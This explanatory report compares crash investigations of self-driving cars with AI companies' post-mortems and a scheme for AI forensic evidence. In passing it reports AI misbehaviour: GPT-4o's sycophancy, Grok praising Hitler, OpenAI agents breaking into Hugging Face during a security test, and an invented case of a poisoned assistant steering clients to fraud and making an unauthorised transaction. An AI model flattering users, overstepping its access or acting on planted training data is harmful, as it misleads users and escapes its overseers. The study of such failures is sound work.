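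Uber had removed some of the safeguards that could have compensated for an inattentive operator. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, partly because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radar and left Volvo's braking on. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also reduced the number of employees in each test car from two to one. Managers could have checked the videos of operators but rarely did. The company had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. It trained operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks but did not design its software to account for them.

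Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on, using 20 versions of the woman's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and stood to benefit from a good result. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the situation on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and the Volvo missed the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

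The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed several contributing factors, including the pedestrian's decision to cross there, Arizona's weak oversight, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which it blamed on an inadequate safety culture. Naming the operator's failure as the probable cause resembles the pattern Leveson describes, in which an inquiry stops once it reaches the human operator. The label seems to have done little harm here, because the board addressed all six of its recommendations to regulators, a motor vehicle association and Uber, and asked for better risk management.

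The board also described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. That is plausible, but she started the stream at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip can't be the reason. Her 73 earlier runs along the same route might explain why she started it.

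Investigators could not tell whether the woman had misjudged the car's speed or expected it to brake for her. Nobody tested the operator for drugs, although Uber's policy required it. The report is also unclear about why the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. In one passage, investigators attribute this to the lack of a crosswalk, while in another they write that the system could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would cross there. The log records each change of label and its effect on the predicted path, but not what in the sensor data caused the change.

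### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then set off again with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired Exponent, a forensic engineering firm, to find out why the car behaved this way. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise's staff dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

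Exponent inspected the car, went through its recorded data frame by frame and interviewed Cruise's engineers. It found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. According to Exponent, just before contact the woman was so close to the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The collision detector used the object's last tracked position to work out where an impact had occurred. That position was wrong, so the detector registered a side impact.

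The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal hit. Its response to a side hit was milder: pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. The car moved off less than a tenth of a second after halting. A camera on its left side showed the woman's lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. Her body resisted the car's motion, which made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others. The car finally stopped because the software classified this difference as a malfunction.

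Exponent also ruled out an obvious possible cause. In the last second before impact, the software repeatedly stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian. A correct label would not have changed what it did next, because after a collision it treated all non-vehicle objects the same way. The error that affected its response was in its estimate of her position.

In Exponent's terms, the false side impact was the root cause of the second movement and the map error was a contributing factor. A fault tree would put both under an AND gate, because the car would probably have stayed stopped if either had been absent. Exponent wrote that the incident as a whole had no single root cause.

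Whether the car could have avoided hitting the woman in the first place is more contentious. Exponent calculated that it would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in its lane. It sent the braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it.

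In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used the same figures to argue that physics did not prevent the car from stopping in time. He also objects to the comparison with human drivers, since the industry promotes its cars on their superior sensors and faster reactions. Exponent has a good case on whether the car could have stopped, because 0.78 seconds leaves no time for recognising what has happened. Koopman's stronger evidence comes from earlier in the recording. While the woman was walking across the Cruise car's lane, before the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. Under California's rules, drivers must slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software had also predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that could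 collide, 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, but it checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path.

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Staff did not mention the dragging in those meetings. They played a video, or tried to, and waited for questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them.

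That last conclusion warrants some caution because Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and General Motors. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention General Motors' own. A forensic review also could not establish which video Cruise had shown to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which later suspended the company's permit. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its employees.

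Together, the two firms covered the mechanism of the crash and the handling of its aftermath, but neither examined the organisation's part in the crash. Exponent excluded Cruise's safety systems and culture from its scope, and Quinn Emanuel left safety processes to people with engineering expertise. So nobody had to explain who approved a design that let a car move by itself straight after hitting someone, or who checked the map. At Tempe, one agency had examined both the mechanism of the crash and the organisation's part in it.

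Koopman fills part of the gap by merging the timelines of the two reports. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, and one later recalled seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. The car was already moving by then, so they could not stop it. Hours later, Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco had to work out for itself that the car had dragged her. Koopman argues that after such a collision a car should stay still until a person has approved any movement. This is a stronger remedy than correcting one map, since other maps will contain other mistakes.

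### Key Largo, 2019

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to decide how far a manufacturer was responsible when the driver was plainly also at fault. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, on a two-lane road in Florida when he dropped his phone. As he reached for it, the car ran a stop sign at 65 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

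Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two people, whereas in Tempe the software never predicted the woman's path correctly. Investigators look at a car's sensors and classifiers when it fails to detect an obstacle, but when it detects the obstacle and drives on, they have to ask how the designers meant it to respond and whether the designers had relied on a driver to act.

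The answer depends on the car's own data, and Tesla said it did not have the crash data that the victims' lawyers wanted. An outside expert then recovered the data from the car's computer. The recovery shows that when a manufacturer says data are missing, that is weak evidence that they are gone, at least while someone still has the hardware. It also shows why investigators want custody of the computer rather than a copy of whatever the company finds on its servers. The recovery alone does not prove that Tesla hid anything, since a company can lose track of a file.

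In August 2025 the jury found against Tesla and awarded $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, and in July 2026 two business-friendly groups filed briefs supporting it. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

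The jury divided responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer. It did not have to decide which change to the car, the road or the instructions given to the driver would have prevented Benavides Leon's death.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, issued a software recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing. On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that 2,895 cars were involved.

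According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the new software. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. The inquiry has not yet produced a finding, and the timing alone cannot show that the repair failed, because the period since the repair covers almost a year and people may report such incidents more readily once the problem is in the news. Investigators would need to know how often the cars met stopped buses before and after the repair.

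Still, the inquiry tests whether a remedy based on a plausible account of the failure works on the road, which the Tempe and San Francisco investigations could not do. If the cars keep passing buses, either the account was incomplete or the remedy did not address it. Uber reran the Tempe crash in simulation with software from September 2018 and reported that the newer version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That result is encouraging, but Uber was testing its own software, and a simulation of one crash is weak evidence of how the software would handle another.

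### Why investigators could solve these crashes

The recorders were inside the cars, and at Tempe investigators could compare Uber's speed and motion data with data from Volvo's modules, which another company had built for another purpose. They could not check the labels and predicted paths this way, because only Uber's system recorded them, and the NTSB worked from a playback that Uber supplied. Exponent was in a weaker position, writing that it had relied on information from Cruise and could not guarantee that this information was accurate or complete.

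After the San Francisco crash, police let Cruise take its car away instead of impounding it as evidence. In exchange, Cruise gave them a copy of a 14-second video that did not include the dragging.

The software stayed unchanged long enough for investigators to study it. The NTSB identified the exact version on the Tempe car and established that Uber's other Volvos of the same model ran the same system, so its findings about that car applied to the rest. In the public copy of Exponent's report, the version numbers of the Cruise car's hardware and software are blacked out, so outside researchers can't tell which version the findings describe, although Cruise's engineers can.

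Investigators also had clearer requirements for judging the cars than exist for a general-purpose model. Traffic law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks, and a skid test shows how quickly a particular car can stop on a particular road. Koopman could therefore argue, without knowing what the designers intended, that the Cruise car's acceleration was wrong.

Legal powers mattered too. Congress has directed the NTSB to determine the probable causes of transport accidents without assigning blame. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were parties to the Tempe inquiry, which gave investigators access to people who understood the machinery. The law also bars the board's reports from evidence in civil suits for damages, which probably makes companies more willing to share what they know. Tesla had no such protection in the Benavides case.

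Quinn Emanuel had Cruise's full cooperation but no power to compel anyone outside the company. It learned about two of the remote staff in Arizona only after Cruise's layoffs in December 2023. One declined to be interviewed and the other did not reply.

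## What have AI companies found when investigating their own failures?

When an AI company investigates its own product, its engineers can usually read the code, compare current settings with earlier ones, run the model again and ask whoever made the last change. Almost no outside investigator can do all of that. Software companies have long written post-mortems, which are reports on what broke, how they noticed and what they changed. The large AI developers have published several since 2025, most of them about models giving worse answers rather than about injuries.

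### Microsoft's incident records

Companies choose which post-mortems to publish, so a handful of them is a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more complete record, Microsoft's internal tickets for incidents between June 2020 and February 2024 in services that host AI models, including OpenAI's GPT series. The researchers, several of whom worked at Microsoft, drew general statistics from hundreds of thousands of tickets and sorted a smaller set of severe incidents by hand.

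Engineers or customers reported 38.3 per cent of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7 per cent for Microsoft's other cloud services. Automatic monitors caught the rest. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to immaturity, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. A monitor that counts failed requests and measures delays will also miss a bad answer that arrives on time with no error code. The monitors raised more false alarms for the AI services too, at 11.0 per cent compared with 3.8 per cent for the other services.

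The severe incidents had these causes:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Faulty processors turn answers into gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers run too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | An upload tool accepts a malformed dataset |
| Customers' use | 14.1% | A badly built query overloads the service |
| Operating errors | 12.7% | Staff use expired credentials |

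The list doesn't include the model itself, probably because Microsoft ran the services while OpenAI trained the GPT models. The percentages also cover only solved cases, because Chen and colleagues left out any severe incident without a detailed root cause analysis. The table therefore doesn't show how often Microsoft's engineers failed to find a cause. Where an incident had several causes, the study recorded only the most prominent one.

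Symptoms were a poor guide to causes, since a strange answer could come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a code defect or a customer's mistake. Engineers often ended an incident without finding out which it was. Bugs caused 21.5 per cent of the severe incidents, but only 7.6 per cent of the repairs were changes to code. Another 15.2 per cent were rollbacks, in which engineers restore an earlier version, and 19.7 per cent of the incidents cleared up by themselves. A successful rollback is good evidence that something in the update was at fault, but it doesn't identify what.

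### Two faults that began in training

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff monitoring early use and feedback knew that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night and began a rollback on Monday, which took about a day.

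*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller explanation three days later. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's "early assessment" was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

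This is plausible, since people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, but it's still a hypothesis. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to train versions with different combinations of the changes and compare them. Three changes make eight combinations, and each additional change doubles the number. OpenAI reported no such comparison, and the expense may have been hard to justify once the rollback had ended the problem.

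The evidence about the organisation is better, because it concerns decisions that OpenAI's own staff made and remembered. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Managers released the model because of those results, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard, because if flattery wins thumbs-up ratings in training, it will probably win them in a trial as well.

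OpenAI found clearer evidence about the cause of a less serious fault, ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reports that, after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, a safety researcher asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in a check of the chatbot's verbal habits. Mentions of goblins had risen by 175 per cent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that an optional personality called "Nerdy" produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. A reward signal meant to pick out good answers had favoured metaphors about creatures, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other personalities.

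OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4, as expected if the explanation was right. But OpenAI reports in *Where the goblins came from* that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Bridge investigators rarely face this problem, because the next bridge is rarely already being built from the same drawings. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added a line to the system prompt of Codex, its coding agent, forbidding irrelevant mentions of goblins, raccoons and pigeons.

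### Three bugs at once

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining of worse answers. The company eventually found three unrelated bugs in the systems that run the models, and *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes them.

The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for a much longer context window. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic shared work among its servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message. Among customers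 who used the same model through Amazon's cloud, misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of requests. In principle, comparing the two groups could have pointed to routing as the cause.

The second bug, a wrong setting on some of Anthropic's Google-designed chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was much harder to find. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and choosing among the likeliest. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was likeliest, and that token was sometimes excluded. Engineers added a workaround for one symptom in December 2024 and removed it on 26 August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the likeliest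 tokens.

That fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran just before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, so the third bug remains only a probable cause for Sonnet 4. They still reversed the change in that model as a precaution.

Anthropic's own tests had missed these problems. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", which kept its scores up. He also quotes the company as saying that privacy rules limit when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially ones that nobody has submitted as feedback, so they could not read many of the exchanges they needed. The rules exist for good reason, but they mean that even a company investigating itself may have only partial evidence.

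Anthropic's first public explanation was incomplete. The 9 September entry in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists two bugs and describes the routing error as affecting "a small percentage" of requests. The post-mortem published on 17 September added a third bug and gave the routing error's peak as 16 per cent.

Critics also noticed a gap in the testing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on its live systems. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact but slightly slower calculation, which is the stronger remedy by the *RCA2* ranking.

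### Grok's instructions

xAI traced two failures of its chatbot Grok to instructions rather than to servers. In May 2025 Grok kept raising the subject of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July Grok praised Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's finding that a code update on 7 July had brought back a set of outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

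Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave different explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users. Three days later, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. All three explanations could be true, because an instruction can bring out something that a model learned in training. xAI could test them by giving the same model the same posts with and without the old instructions, and then giving those instructions to a different model. The company published its new system prompt, but that does not show which explanations are correct.

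### Seven weeks of complaints about Claude Code

The most detailed post-mortem so far is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April 2026. Users had been complaining since early March that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company first implied that nothing was wrong, and later that it had made some changes for users' benefit.

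Anthropic's engineers quickly ruled out the servers and the interface through which other companies' programs reach the model. That left the scaffold, where they found three unrelated changes:

| Change | Dates | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter reasoning, weaker answers |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it again on every turn |
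| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Poorer code |

The first change lowered the default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model works before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests suggested that medium effort would save a lot of time and make the model only slightly less intelligent. Anthropic announced the change on screen and later made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. Anthropic made the change without error and the software did what its designers intended, so nothing failed by Leveson's definition. Anthropic called it the wrong trade-off only after customers objected.

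The second change did contain a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning traces, the text it wrote while working towards each answer or action, so it has a record of why it made its previous edits. Anthropic keeps recently processed text in a temporary store, or cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. If a session sits idle, the text leaves the cache, and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. Engineers therefore decided that Claude Code should drop the old traces once when a user returned after more than an hour.

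After a session had been idle for an hour, every later request made the servers discard all but the latest block of the model's reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the servers discarded even the reasoning for the current step. The agent kept editing files with less and less record of why it was making the edits, so users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

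Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from the people looking for it. One involved message queuing and ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers who tested the public version did not see it either. Anthropic does not explain how either experiment hid the bug. In forensic terms, the investigators were testing an intact part without knowing that its difference from the broken one mattered.

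This helps explain why it took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and it involved the interaction between the scaffold, the interface to the model and the handling of reasoning, so no single piece of code looked wrong. It had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. It also arrived three weeks into a run of complaints, when a new symptom could easily be mistaken for part of the earlier problem. Anthropic admits that in early March it had trouble distinguishing the reports from ordinary complaints.

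Anthropic calls idle sessions a "corner case". Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted eleven open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in them than in fresh sessions. He is only one developer. Anthropic could have calculated how many sessions the bug affected, but it published no figure.

The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation) and used a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both models tested. Anthropic did not publish the number of tests or the margin of error, and if it ran many tests, one such drop could be due to chance. Even weak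 evidence was enough to justify deleting the line, though, because doing so had almost no downside.

Anthropic also had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when it had enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging for investigators, although Anthropic already knew the bug was there and did not report how many false leads Opus 4.7 produced.

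### An outside audit of 6,852 sessions

Customers had been investigating too. In early April, Stella Laurenzo filed a long complaint on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. She is an executive at the chipmaker AMD, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. Ben Vanik did the data analysis, according to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). His text, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls.

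Vanik measured whether Claude Code looked at files before changing them:

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files it had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

Vanik blamed shorter reasoning, and linked the decline to a change that hid reasoning traces from users. Anthropic introduced the change in stages, raising the share of hidden traces from 1.5 per cent on 5 March to 100 per cent a week later. But by Vanik's own figures, the median trace had already shrunk by about 67 per cent in late February, when every trace was still visible, so hiding the traces cannot have caused that drop.

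Boris Cherny, of Anthropic's Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only what users could see. He suggested that Claude, which had done the analysis for Vanik, might have mistaken hidden reasoning for absent reasoning. This only partly answers Vanik, who had estimated the length of the hidden traces from a code attached to each one. The code tracked the length closely in 7,146 cases where he had both. Cherny offered two other causes for the February drop. On 9 February Anthropic had begun letting the model decide how long to reason, and in early March it had lowered the default effort.

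The dates in Vanik's data do not fit Anthropic's later post-mortem, published in April, very well. The decline was under way by mid-February, but the first change the post-mortem lists came on 4 March. The caching bug overlapped with his data for only a week, and the length limit was introduced after the data ended. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) overstates the match when it describes the audit's symptoms as closely aligned with Anthropic's three causes. The best candidate for the cause of the February decline is the change of 9 February, which the post-mortem does not mention.

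Vanik's workload also grew, from at most three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March, across ten projects. His good period contains only about 1,200 edits, going by his percentages, compared with about 15,000 for 8 to 23 March. Even within the good period, files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the first few days to 5.2 in the week of 9 February, so he had no stable baseline. Earlier logs might have provided one, but he says Claude had deleted his files from January.

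Another of his measures, the number of times a script fired, is weaker than it looks. The script detected phrases such as "should I continue" and stopped Claude Code from quitting early. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But he wrote it in response to the trouble, so unless he also ran it over older transcripts, the earlier zero doesn't show that the behaviour was absent before then.

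The decline was probably real for this team, since the counts of reads and edits come straight from the logs and the fall is large, but Vanik could not trace it to its cause. He might have come close for the caching bug, because Claude Code runs on the customer's own computer, and a record of everything it sent to Anthropic's servers would probably have included the repeated instruction to discard reasoning. Vanik did intercept traffic, but he did so to check what the servers sent back.

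### What the companies did not publish

Many customers suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had cut reasoning to save it. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that the problems had specific technical causes, and it has repeatedly denied degrading its models on purpose. An investigator cannot determine the motive from a post-mortem about mechanisms, because the caching bug works the same way whether engineers wanted faster responses or lower bills. The investigator would need the messages and meeting notes in which managers approved the changes, the kind of material that Quinn Emanuel read at Cruise.

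Users also reported problems that Anthropic did not address. Some wrote on Reddit that Claude Code was passing work to a cheaper model, Haiku, more often than they expected, and one wrote that the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. InfoQ accepts the second report. A copy of the prompt with a date and version number would show whether it is correct.

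A company can also investigate carefully and still miss a fault. In October 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that OpenAI's Codex team had found no single large fault behind complaints about its coding agent, only shifts in behaviour and several smaller problems. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), by an outside developer, reported that a security measure that ran before the main program started had been causing trouble since a release on 1 October, a month before the OpenAI report. The developer says he sent OpenAI the cause, a way to reproduce the problem and measurements on 8 January, and that a fix followed the next day. The bug may explain only a few of the complaints. He could find it because OpenAI publishes the code of the Codex program, but customers cannot inspect the servers behind it.

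Most of these cases became public because users had already noticed them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the OECD and the European Union's AI Act define incidents mainly by harm that has already happened, a definition that a few weeks of bad code would seldom meet. A company that finds such a fault before its customers do can therefore usually keep the report to itself. Even with Microsoft's cooperation, Chen and colleagues had to withhold the exact number of incidents because of company policy.

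## What evidence does an AI failure leave behind?

An AI failure rarely leaves a broken part. The model that sent £9,000 to a stranger still works and may keep serving other customers while the retailer investigates. Investigators have to rely on records instead, many of which exist only if somebody decided to keep them before the failure.

The idea of a forensic science for AI failures dates from 2020, when Baggili and Behzadan argued in *Founding the Domain of AI Forensics* that such failures were inevitable and would need the equivalent of an autopsy. They wanted investigators to establish the sequence of events, where the failure occurred, whether anyone caused it on purpose and who was responsible. The evidence would come from the training process, the hardware, the surrounding software and the model itself. Their plan predates today's agents, so it has little on the prompts, retrieval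 stores and tool commands that matter in cases like the refund.

### Nine layers, from seconds to years

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) includes those newer records in an order of volatility, which ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. Investigators of ordinary computers already use such a ranking, copying working memory before the disk and the disk before archived backups. The version for AI systems has nine layers, starting with the shortest-lived.

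| Layer | What destroys it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory: the model's intermediate calculations, on the chips that run it | The next calculation, often within the same request | Whoever runs the chips |
| 2. The assembled context window | The end of the request, unless someone saves a copy | Whoever runs the scaffold or the model's servers |
| 3. Messages and tool commands in transit | Delivery, unless someone is recording the traffic | Whoever controls the network |
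| 4. Working memory of the scaffold and server software | A restart | Whoever runs those computers |
| 5. Logs of requests, responses and routing | Deletion, or a decision never to write them | The deployer, the provider or both |
| 6. The retrieval store | Ordinary updates to its documents | Usually the deployer |
| 7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and its memory files | Later changes, or software that never saved them | The deployer, or a user who runs the agent at home |
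| 8. The model's weights | Little, though the provider may replace or retire the model | The developer |
| 9. Training data and training records | Very little | The developer |

Accelerator memory would be the closest equivalent to the broken surface of the nylon connector, because it contains the calculation that produced the harmful output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call its recovery "largely aspirational" with current tools. Recovery usually requires equipment installed before the incident.

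Their rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, however useful the durable evidence might be. By the next morning, the top three layers are gone unless someone was recording them. An investigator who arrived at the retailer then would start with layer four, making sure nobody restarts the agent's servers, and would next copy the logs and take a dated copy of the retrieval store. The retrieval store copy is urgent because an employee who tidies up the records of the two customers with the same name would remove the best evidence of the cause.

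### Who can reach the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that an investigation depends more on what the investigator can access than on the type of AI system. They distinguish three levels of access. White-box access covers the model's weights and training records, which normally only its developer has. Grey-box access covers the deployment's logs, prompts, retrieval store, tool records and settings. A company that has built a service on somebody else's model usually has this level of access. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and timings, which are often all an outside regulator has at the start.

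Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference access makes with an invented case. A financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and later makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm, which has grey-box access, finds that a suspicious entry in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that the policy checks ran as configured. The developer, which has white-box access, links the steering to examples planted in the model's training data. The regulator can show a pattern of harmful answers by experimenting on a substitute model, but cannot tell whether the cause lay in the real model or in its inputs. By then the provider has also updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate confidence in the firm's findings as medium, the developer's as high and the regulator's as low.

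From this they infer what they call an inversion, in which the developer keeps the most durable evidence, which is often also the most explanatory. The people first harmed can usually get only short-lived evidence, and only if someone saved it. The PocketOS case fits this pattern because Jer Crane had the agent's messages but neither Anthropic's weights nor Railway's internal records.

But the invented case favours their argument because its cause lies in the training data, where the developer has the greatest advantage. The causes of the £9,000 refund lay in the retrieval store, the payment limit and the retailer's own decisions. The retailer could find all of these with grey-box access, and examining the model's weights would add very little. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that methods only a developer can use, such as tracing an output back to particular training examples, give indications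 rather than proof.

An investigator's access rarely fits neatly into one of the three levels. In the summer of 2026, for example, outside investigators studied an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them some of its best evidence, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning traces, which customers of a commercial model seldom see. But they could not query the main model involved, which even a black-box investigator can normally do, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

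Their records were also incomplete. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which the investigators had to reconstruct. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had wiped it. The investigators couldn't tell from the transcripts alone how much was missing, so Wijk and colleagues compared them with a dump of the messages that the agents had posted to one another. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

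Dehghantanha and Homayoun turn their scheme into a workflow. An investigator establishes the level of access, lists the evidence available at that level, collects the most volatile items first, preserves them with a record of who handled them, and reports each finding with a stated level of confidence. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the workflow on a body of real investigations. The ranking of evidence is plausible without such a test, because it follows from how the systems work. The confidence ratings are more doubtful, because they come from a story written with the answer already known, and nobody has checked how often a "high confidence" finding is right.

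### Proving which model it was

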